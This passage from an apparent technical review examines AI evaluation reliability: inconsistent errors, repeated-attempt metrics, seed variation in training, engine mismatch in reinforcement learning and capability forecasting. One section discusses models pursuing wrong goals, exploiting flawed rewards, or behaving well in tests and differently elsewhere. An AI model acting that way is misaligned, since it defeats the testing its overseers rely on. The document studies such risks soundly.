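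It could matter more on SWE-bench. Each attempt had a limit of one hour and 250 messages, and an agent that reached either limit received the score for unchanged code. A slow server could therefore turn a success into a failure, and the longest attempts would be most at risk. *Hot Mess* does not report how often this happened. As a precaution, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes any run that shows signs of an infrastructure failure, such as a dead container or no tool calls, before it measures how much the results vary.

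The absolute level of error-incoherence also depends on the formula. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a version based on KL divergence, the measure of difference between probabilities from an earlier section. The paper also gives a version based on the Brier score, which uses squared differences. A model that picks one of four letters at random has an error-incoherence of 0.5 by the Brier version and about 0.93 by the KL version. The KL figure depends on the arbitrary value, $10^{-12}$, that the researchers substitute for zero probabilities because the formula cannot handle them.

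Asking the commercial models for a probability for each option, instead of a single letter, avoided much of this problem. Both versions of the measure rose with reasoning length, so the trend does not depend on the formula. But a value of 0.9 from one version is not comparable with 0.5 from the other.

### Whether longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors

Comparing long and short attempts at the same question rules out the simplest explanation, that harder questions need more reasoning, but it doesn't rule out others. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can support any of them. Long attempts at these questions would give more varied answers with any model, because of the question itself.

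Uncertainty could also cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistent answers. A model choosing between two candidates, like the two actresses in the previous section, may reason for longer and also be more likely to give different answers across runs. The long reasoning would then be a symptom of the uncertainty and would not itself cause the inconsistency.

Only an experiment that changes the length of reasoning can settle whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. In the closest experiment Hägele and colleagues ran, they gave models a larger reasoning budget, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct itself. But they also cite Ghosal and colleagues, who lengthened reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" and found that outputs became more varied. Inserting words may not have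 the same effect as letting a model extend its own reasoning. A better test would continue each of many half-finished attempts both briefly and at length, then compare how much the final answers vary.

A related study of newer models shows that difficulty can produce such a correlation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates were consistent with the laws of probability. Estimates were less coherent when reasoning was longer, but the paper attributes this to difficulty and found no evidence that longer reasoning on a given question makes a difference. This does not refute the result in *Hot Mess*, because *Latent Coherence* measured a different kind of coherence, whether a model's estimates agree with one another.

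*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) seems to contradict it more directly. The paper finds that reasoning makes errors more alike. On MATH-500, its measure of this similarity was above 0.45 for reasoning models and lower for the others. The two results could both be true if reasoning models share their wrong answers more than other models do, but the longest attempts of any one reasoning model are still its least consistent.

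An operator can use the correlation without knowing its cause. If an attempt runs much longer than the model usually needs for that task, its result deserves an extra check.

### From wrong answers to wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues extrapolate from these results to suggest that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

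The evidence for this is thin, partly because error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, but its few consistent failures could still be the dangerous ones. The researchers say they care mainly about what errors look like and less about how often they occur. That is a reasonable purpose for a measure, but a safety argument must also account for how much bias remains and how much harm it does. One advantage of inconsistent bad behaviour is that many copies of a model are less likely to work towards the same harmful result.

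A bigger difficulty is that bias can come from ignorance as well as from pursuing a wrong goal. A small model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably doesn't know any chemistry. If bias falls in larger models, this shows that they know more, but it is very little evidence of what they would try to achieve. To test the larger claim about goals, researchers could train models to pursue a known wrong goal, check that the resulting failures appear as bias, and then measure how the balance between bias and variance changes as the models grow.

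Even then, the measure could only detect a wrong goal that affected behaviour in the test. A model that behaved well in tests and differently elsewhere would show no bias. High variance can also be compatible with having a goal, as when a good poker player deliberately bluffs at random.

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the same kind. This is true, but we can't infer from it which systems training tends to find. Systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, and training produces them reliably.

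Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, so they can't use it to measure hidden or open-ended goals, and that they did not investigate why error-incoherence rises. They also divide bias into the model's failure to meet the training objective and the objective's failure to match what the developers wanted. They believe their tasks contained little of the second kind, and worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly. This is an important exception to their conclusion, since a model that learns to exploit a flawed reward would probably do so consistently.

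An engineer also cannot tell from a high error-incoherence what to repair. An agent may delete the wrong file because it lost track of an instruction it read much earlier, because it never checked what the file contained, or because it knew both and judged badly. Targeted changes can help separate these causes. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the mistake, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If a prompt to look for more information prevents it, the agent had failed to check. Mistakes that persist despite both changes are more likely to come from bad judgement. Serval's experiment in the previous section is a small example of the first test, since a reminder of the true count corrected the model in all 20 runs.

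### Succeeding every time and succeeding at least once

Someone who lets an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often it will succeed every time. Researchers write $\text{pass}^k$ for the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed and pass@$k$ for the chance that at least one does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

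If an agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds on all five of five attempts is 33%, and the probability that it succeeds at least once is 99.97%. If it instead always completes 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, its average success rate is still 80%, but both measures, averaged over the tasks, are also 80% for any number of attempts. The difference between the two measures therefore indicates how inconsistent the agent is.

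It also gives a convenient way to calculate error-incoherence from published scores. With every term averaged over the tasks,

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{pass}^1-\text{pass}^2}{1-\text{pass}^1}.$$

A high pass@$k$ is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a high pass@$k$ does not predict what further training could achieve.

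If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the usual estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Both are correct on average but can mislead a tester who applies them to one task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts, for which the first formula gives a $\text{pass}^8$ of 2.2%. The paper treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 17%. With nine successes the formula gives 20%, and with ten it gives 100%, so a single lucky attempt can greatly change the estimate.

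Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ gives steadier estimates, but they are too high on average. For a task with a true success rate of 95%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 36%. A tester who estimates that chance this way from 20 attempts will get 52% on average.

### Repeated attempts by newer agents

Several benchmarks from 2026 report these measures, and most find substantial inconsistency. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and $\text{pass}^3$. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds mixed results in 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks by whether an agent always, sometimes or never solves them, a breakdown that is easier to act on than an average.

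*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts, and its $\text{pass}^{20}$, the probability of succeeding in all 20 attempts at a task, was 46.89%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its $\text{pass}^{20}$ would have been about 0.002%, so most of its successes must have come from tasks that it completes almost every time.

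These two figures also limit its error-incoherence. Since $\text{pass}^2$ can't be lower than $\text{pass}^{20}$, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{0.5831-0.4689}{1-0.5831} \approx 0.27.$$

A retry after one of Astra's failures would have succeeded at most about 27% of the time, so its errors on this benchmark were mostly consistent. Kimi-K3, by contrast, completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its $\text{pass}^{20}$ was only 17.60%. Two recent models can therefore fail in nearly opposite ways on the same tasks. The models' ranking also depends on the measure, since Astra came fifth for average success and second for $\text{pass}^{20}$, just behind Claude Opus 5 with 47.53%. These scores are not sorted by reasoning length, so they don't test the main result of *Hot Mess*.

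*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also includes recent models, with three attempts at each analytical task. On one type of task, Astra's $\text{pass}^3$ and pass@3 were equal, so every task had the same result in all three attempts. On another type, 11 of 13 agents had a $\text{pass}^3$ of zero. This means only that no task succeeded three times out of three, which is not enough to establish the recurring failures the paper describes. For the failures to be consistent, pass@3 would also have to be near zero.

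Consistent errors seem especially common on easy questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated many versions of simple problems by changing their numbers and found that most of a model's failures came from a few of these values. Taking more samples made this pattern clearer because the random errors averaged out. This agrees with the *Hot Mess* finding that larger models' errors on easy questions are more consistent.

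### Measuring the reliability of agents

Success on repeated attempts is only part of what makes an agent dependable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore borrow four requirements from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with 12 scores in all.

| Requirement | What the tester does | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | runs each task five times | whether the result, the kinds of action, their order, and the cost stay the same |
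| Robustness | adds tool faults, changes data formats, rewords the request | accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | asks the agent how confident it is in its finished work | whether its confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds |
| Safety | has another model look for broken rules | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

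The score for consistent results is the average of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ from the first section. With enough runs, it equals 1 minus four times the average variance, so the invented models A and B would score 0.20 and 0.64. Model B is more consistent by this score even though its errors are more incoherent, because the score covers all of a model's attempts, while error-incoherence covers only its errors. Using only five runs inflates the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

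The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Including the faulty tasks made calibration look worse, because an agent that is rightly confident seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

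Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. They handled injected faults and changed formats well, but rewording a request reduced the accuracy of many models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

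The comparison between reliability and accuracy is less striking than it looks, because most models already scored close to the maximum for faults and formats, which left those parts of the overall reliability score little room to rise. An agent that always fails also counts as perfectly consistent. If it improves to completing each task half the time, its accuracy rises from 0 to 50% but its consistency falls from 1 to 0. The separate results, such as better calibration alongside persistently low consistency, are therefore more useful than the overall trend.

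Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They agree that a perfect model would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect, and their accuracy alone doesn't show which precautions an agent needs.

They leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with a severity of 0.5 scores 0.95, and so does one that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks with the maximum severity of 1, perhaps by deleting a customer's records each time.

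## Why repeated training gives models that behave differently

Most experiments so far kept one model's weights fixed and varied the input, the sampling or the server. Training the same network again on the same data produces a new set of weights $W$, and the new model may fail on inputs that the old one handled well. This affects anyone who retrains a model already in use or has to judge whether a new training method is better than an old one.

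### What changes between two runs

Training starts from random weights. The software takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. It moves the weights a short distance, set by the learning rate, and repeats the process with the next batch. The training seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Many training recipes also include switching off random parts of the network at each step or randomly altering the training images, and the seed fixes those choices too.

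*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways the software can still cause differences. Parallel processes that prepare the data may finish in a different order, which changes the order of the examples. Some libraries time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. Some operations in the training software of 2020 used atomic adds, whose order, and therefore rounding, can vary even between identical runs. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early rounding difference affects every later step.

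Pham and colleagues measured these effects with six image networks, training each one 16 times per setting. With no seeds fixed, the accuracy of a small network called LeNet5 ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of its 16 runs stayed below 20%. Even without such failures, another network's accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%.

Pham and colleagues then fixed every seed, so that only the software could differ. A larger network trained 16 times on the same type of GPU still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. If such runs follow a bell curve, this range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. They mention a paper that claimed a 0.8-point improvement over the same network, but identical runs commonly differ by at least that much.

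Accuracy on single classes varied far more. The share of camel pictures that the larger network recognised ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. But camels were the most extreme class, and the percentages match 8 and 19 out of 21, so the range may be based on very few pictures.

Developers can remove this variation by preparing the data in one process and allowing only deterministic operations, which can slow training. The run is then repeatable, but the seed is still arbitrary, and a different seed would produce a different model.

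### Equal on the standard test, different elsewhere

An earlier section described two rules for refusing requests, one based on harm and the other on alarming words, that score equally well on any test collected in the same way as the training data. Two models trained with different random seeds could learn different rules. This is an example of underspecification, a gap between what developers want from a model and what their training and testing enforce.

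*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises experiments at Google in which only the training seed changed. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and all 50 did almost equally well on the usual ImageNet test. They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of pictures with blur, pixelation and other damage. On some kinds of damage, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it did on clean pictures. A copy that did well on one kind of damage could do badly on another.

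These ratios can exaggerate the problem. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly varied, so even a modest spread elsewhere is many times larger. But the same pattern appeared in medical systems, where a modest spread matters. Models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that identify skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed.

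The Google group also took a much larger image model, already trained on 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned it repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The variation was similar. Starting from one well-trained model therefore doesn't remove the problem. This matters for language models because most developers only fine-tune them.

### Fine-tuning a language model five times

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They then measured how often each pair of resulting models gave the same answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across seeds, but two models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.83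 points, and two models disagreed on 20.9% of the questions.

These figures can show whether a seed changes answers one by one or many at once. If the answers to $N$ questions change independently and two models disagree on a share $d$ of them, the standard deviation of the score should be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}.$$

This gives 0.28 points for BoolQ (3,270 questions), close to the observed value, and 1.3 points for WiC (638 questions), less than half the observed value. On WiC, the seeds therefore seem to have produced models that were better or worse on many questions at once.

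The most extreme result was on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give these figures, and a model that had learned nothing would score about 47.3%. If that is what happened, no run scored near the average. Du and Nguyen, in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, object more generally to using the standard deviation alone, and compare it with six other measures.

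One example that Bui and colleagues emphasise can't be right. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% on a paraphrase task, but say pairs of models were both correct on only 52.3% of it. If each model is wrong on fewer than 10% of the questions, both must be right on at least 80%. The other results quoted here don't have this problem. The study also found that no seed, including the popular choice of 42, was reliably better than the rest.

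*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, says that few studies have measured how the random seed affects a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. It fine-tunes each model with three seeds and uses the average and the majority result, so that one unusual run does not decide the conclusion.

### Skills that only some runs learn

The RTE and LeNet5 results suggest that training runs can split into successes and failures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%. If using a larger network raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%.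 A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump.

Part of the evidence comes from small networks that learned to add numbers. Researchers trained networks of many sizes, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested each network on longer numbers than those in its training data. The scores fell into a high group and a low group, and the share of runs in the high group grew gradually with network size.

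Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so one group of researchers instead replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored almost zero. At 10% questions, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every run scored roughly at the guessing level or better. With a model three times as large, every run reached that level at 10% questions.

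The split remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a smooth measure of error, so the scoring rule did not cause it. But the runs that scored near zero had failed to answer in the required format, so the experiment shows that learning a format can depend on the seed and is weaker evidence that knowledge does. Damaging and retraining a finished model may also differ from training one from scratch.

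In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public Pythia models could continue a string that had appeared earlier in the text. They used ten fully trained models at each of five sizes, each trained from a different seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the string, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The step at which models learned it varied by seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

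They also found that several attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to use, had to learn to select the right ones. When the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads into the previous saved version of the model, it recovered most of the ability. Their main tests use one prompt per skill, which makes the timing precise but provides little evidence about broader abilities.

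By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs and found language modelling largely stable across seeds. Models of every size and seed began to do better than guessing at around step 1,000. Both results can be true, because broad benchmarks average over many skills, most of which a model may be able to learn easily. The seed matters most for a skill that a model is only just large enough to learn.

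### When one engine writes and another learns

Infrastructure can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. To save time, developers use a fast serving engine to generate the answers and a different engine to calculate the gradients. The engines load the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token, which is called training-inference mismatch.

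Let $q$ be the probability that the generating engine gives to a token and $p$ the probability from the training engine. Their ratio is

$$r = \frac{p}{q}.$$

Training is on-policy when a model learns from answers sampled from its own current probabilities. The usual gradient formula assumes this. If $r$ is not 1, the answers come from $q$ while the gradient improves $p$, so the training is off-policy even though both engines hold the same weights.

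In an example with an exaggerated gap, the model has to choose between "so" and "thus", which are equally good and both lead to a reward of 1.

| | "so" | "thus" |
|---|---|---|
| probability in the generating engine, $q$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| probability in the training engine, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| effect of one sample on the lead of "so" | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| ratio $r$ | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The third row is the gradient of the log probability, measured on the gap between the two logits. If samples came from $p$, the effects would cancel. Because they come from $q$, the average effect is

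$$0.6(0.5) - 0.4(0.5) = 0.1,$$

and training makes "so" more probable for no good reason. If both words led to a reward of −1, training would make it less probable. Multiplying each sample's effect by $r$ fixes this:

$$0.6(0.83)(0.5) - 0.4(1.25)(0.5) = 0.$$

Real gaps are usually much smaller, but there are exceptions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference was small in each batch, but the ratio for a few tokens was near 2.7 or its inverse. In one greedy answer, two continuations of "The problem states" were nearly tied. The generating engine produced "that", while the training engine would have produced a colon and a new line.

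The paper's main experiment tests whether a mismatch between the probabilities computed in generation and in training does any harm. Its system, VeXact, removes the mismatch by using the same batch-invariant kernels for both. With an ordinary serving engine, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, then got worse, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. In one common setup, a small dense model's reward collapsed to almost zero, but with VeXact it stayed at about 0.93. Repeats with two more seeds gave the same pattern.

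Only the generating engine changed, so this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training, although the tests cover only mathematics. The damage is in the weights, so a repeatable server can't undo it later. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) similarly describes training as improving the model that the training engine computes, while users get the model that the serving engine computes.

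### Whether the mismatch grows during training

Researchers disagree about what causes the mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, treat it as an optimisation problem. When they trained a 4-billion-weight model, the mismatch rose sharply and accuracy collapsed, both around step 300. A learning rate ten times lower kept the mismatch down. They suggest that noisy gradients move the weights into regions where rounding differences have larger effects.

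Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find instead that the part due to rounding stays almost constant. They use the term more broadly, to include cases where the generating engine still has older weights because the system updates it only occasionally. Their calculation separates the two causes exactly:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

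Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the training engine's probability with the older weights. With an 8-bit generating engine, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token, while the lag of an engine with old weights grew a hundredfold. Lag also distorts the next update, which then increases the lag.

These runs lasted only 40 steps and used dense models with at most 1.7 billion weights, so they can't rule out growth at step 300. Zhang and colleagues also use a different measure. They add up the difference over a whole answer, so their figure rises when answers get longer, even if the difference per token stays the same. Answers did become about three times as long, but this happened around step 100, so length can't fully explain a rise at step 300.

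Mismatch also depends on the type of model. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that it stayed stable in a dense model but increased during training in a mixture-of-experts model, even at 16-bit precision. They attribute the increase to the engines selecting different experts. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary rounding explains the many small differences, while selecting different experts greatly increases the rare large ones.

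In the VeXact results, removing the mismatch prevented the collapse without any change to the training method, which is evidence against optimisation being the only cause. A lower learning rate can still help, because smaller steps limit how far each distorted gradient moves the weights.

### Remedies for the mismatch

Importance weighting multiplies each token's gradient by $r$, as in the example. This is correct on average for each token, but a single large ratio can dominate a batch. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 50% and the generating engine gives it 0.1%, its weight is 500. Most systems therefore cap the ratio, often at 2, which leaves some of the original distortion. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a dense model with an 8-bit generating engine lost accuracy without this correction and matched the 16-bit run with it. Zhang and colleagues tried several forms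 of importance weighting, and only the version that caps each token's ratio prevented collapse.

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens with low probability. Suppose a token's odds are three times as high in the training engine as in the generating engine. The ratio of the training engine's probability to the generating engine's is then 1.2 if the training engine gives the token a probability of 90%, but 2.8 if it gives 10%. Their method sets the cap at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability, which limits the change in odds equally at every probability. They compared it with other remedies on three mixture-of-experts models, two of which appear below.

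| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| no reinforcement learning | 28.93 | 67.84 |
| no correction | 30.99 | 68.26 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 68.53 |
| cap of 2 | 31.40 | 69.14 |
| ignoring tokens with extreme ratios | 34.18 | 68.99 |
| cap that depends on confidence | 34.78 | 69.88 |

The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three seeds. The new cap did best on all three models, but its lead on the smaller model depends on the setting. The best of the other positive values tried in place of 2.3 gave 34.08, lower than the score of the method that ignores extreme ratios.

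The papers' results differ most on FP16, the more precise of the two 16-bit formats. The VeXact paper cites two studies that found FP16 made training more stable, but in the table it hardly helps. Differences in which experts the two engines choose may explain this, because smaller rounding errors don't guarantee that both choose the same ones. But Zhang and colleagues also found higher precision insufficient on dense models, which have no experts, so that result remains unexplained.

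For mixtures of experts, a developer can make the training engine reuse the generating engine's choice of experts, which halved the divergence in the earlier test by Ma and colleagues. An option with less overhead is to keep the router in 16-bit format when the rest of the generating engine uses 8 bits. Qiu and colleagues found that this reduced the mismatch, and that a 32-bit router reduced it only slightly more.

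Matching kernels remove the numerical part completely, but they run more slowly and someone has to maintain them for both engines. In the VeXact experiments, a combined method with less overhead came close to the same result. It caps the ratios of single tokens and discards whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch. Choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork without an exact run for comparison.

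None of these numerical fixes helps with old weights. Li and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts the average distortion, which is the 0.1 in the example. Training with this correction reached 46.5% accuracy with an 8-bit engine, the same as on-policy training, but only 12.2% with an engine that kept its original weights throughout. Adding importance weighting raised the second figure to 32.0%. A developer should therefore measure both the numerical mismatch and the lag before choosing a remedy, and update the generating engine more often if the lag is larger.

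### Planning training runs on a small budget

A developer should vary the seed at the stage they will repeat, which for most is fine-tuning. Five seeds are a reasonable start, though they give the standard deviation only to within about 35%. If the budget allows, two more runs with one of those seeds show how much variation comes from the software alone.

Five training runs are too few to rule out occasional failure. If 20% of random seeds produce a failed run, there is a 67% chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. Even if all five runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If all ten succeed, that upper limit falls to 26%. Anyone who sees one run fail outright should therefore do at least ten runs, and report the share of failures separately from the average of the successful runs.

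Developers who train a model from scratch can rarely repeat the whole run. To get a rough idea of how the full model would vary, they can train a much smaller version with ten different seeds, which shows whether a skill depends on chance at that size, or retrain the large model's last layers many times, as Zhao and colleagues did. For reinforcement learning, three seeds are a practical minimum. Developers should also log answer length and the average and largest difference between the engines' log probabilities, and do one run with matching kernels if possible. Averages alone are not enough, because in one of the VeXact comparisons the usual measures of divergence stayed normal for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

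Testing costs far less than training, so every model should take several shifted tests. Good choices follow from how real use will differ from the training data:

- inputs from a source missing from training, such as a new camera, hospital or customer group
- results for each subgroup separately, even if the overall score is stable
- ordinary damage, such as blurred images or misspelt text
- longer inputs or tasks than any in training
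- cases where a tempting shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a female engineer for a model that may link jobs to gender.

The tester should use greedy decoding on a repeatable server, or many samples per question, so that sampling noise isn't mistaken for a difference between models. The tester can then compare the spread between seeds on each test with $\sqrt{d/2N}$. If the spread is much larger, the models have probably learned different rules for that kind of input, and more questions of the same kind can help identify those rules.

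## Predicting behaviour that has not been observed

Extra tests on several training seeds show how finished models behave on existing questions. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to predict how it will do on untried tasks, or over a million conversations when testers have read a thousand. Few people record such predictions in a form that anyone can check. To find out how good a prediction is, a forecaster has to write it down before the test, score it afterwards, and compare the score with a simple baseline's.

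### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster can score "an 80% chance that this agent completes this invoice", because the agent then either completes it or doesn't, but nobody can score the vaguer claim that the agent "should cope well with invoices". Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

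$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose an agent tries five tasks that look easy and five that look hard, and completes four of the easy tasks and one of the hard. Three people made forecasts in advance.

| Forecaster | Forecast for easy tasks | Forecast for hard tasks | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.5 |
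| careful | 80% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.8 |
| overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.196 | 0.8 |

The baseline forecaster gave every task a 50% chance of success, based only on the agent's usual completion rate. These forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which tasks to give the agent. The careful forecaster was just as well calibrated and also distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. The overconfident forecaster distinguished them equally well, but two confident mistakes erased 40% of the advantage over the baseline.

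AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Rabanser and colleagues' predictability scores for agents cover both calibration and separation.

### From smaller models to larger ones

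Developers often train a series of small models before they pay for a large one. They measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. Loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. It falls along a smooth curve as models grow and train on more text, a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues named "scaling laws" in 2020. Developers can forecast the large model's loss quite reliably by extending the curve to its planned size.

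Users care about particular skills, though, and these are harder to forecast. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size do no better than chance and show no upward trend, while larger models do well. Testing only the small models would have given no reason to expect the skill. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of scoring method can create such a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

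This reply was useful because a forecaster can predict the smooth quantity and convert it to the score that matters. But it doesn't explain every jump, since the split Zhao and colleagues found between training runs remained even with a smooth score.

More recent work has tested how often the extrapolation succeeds. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used smaller models to predict the results of one with 6.9 billion weights. They predicted its average score over many tasks accurately, but individual tasks were harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve,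 showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

The forecast can also depend on details that seem unimportant. On the question-answering task CoQA, one set of training data looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one study and went up and down in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

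The 39% figure could change, however, because some of the 28 irregular tasks might become predictable with more models or better measurements. In one of the studies that Lourie and colleagues compared, a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the other study, whose models covered a wider range. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of such scores as a challenge, so a developer should check that a task has followed a curve before extending the curve.

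Experts can also be wrong about the next generation of models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

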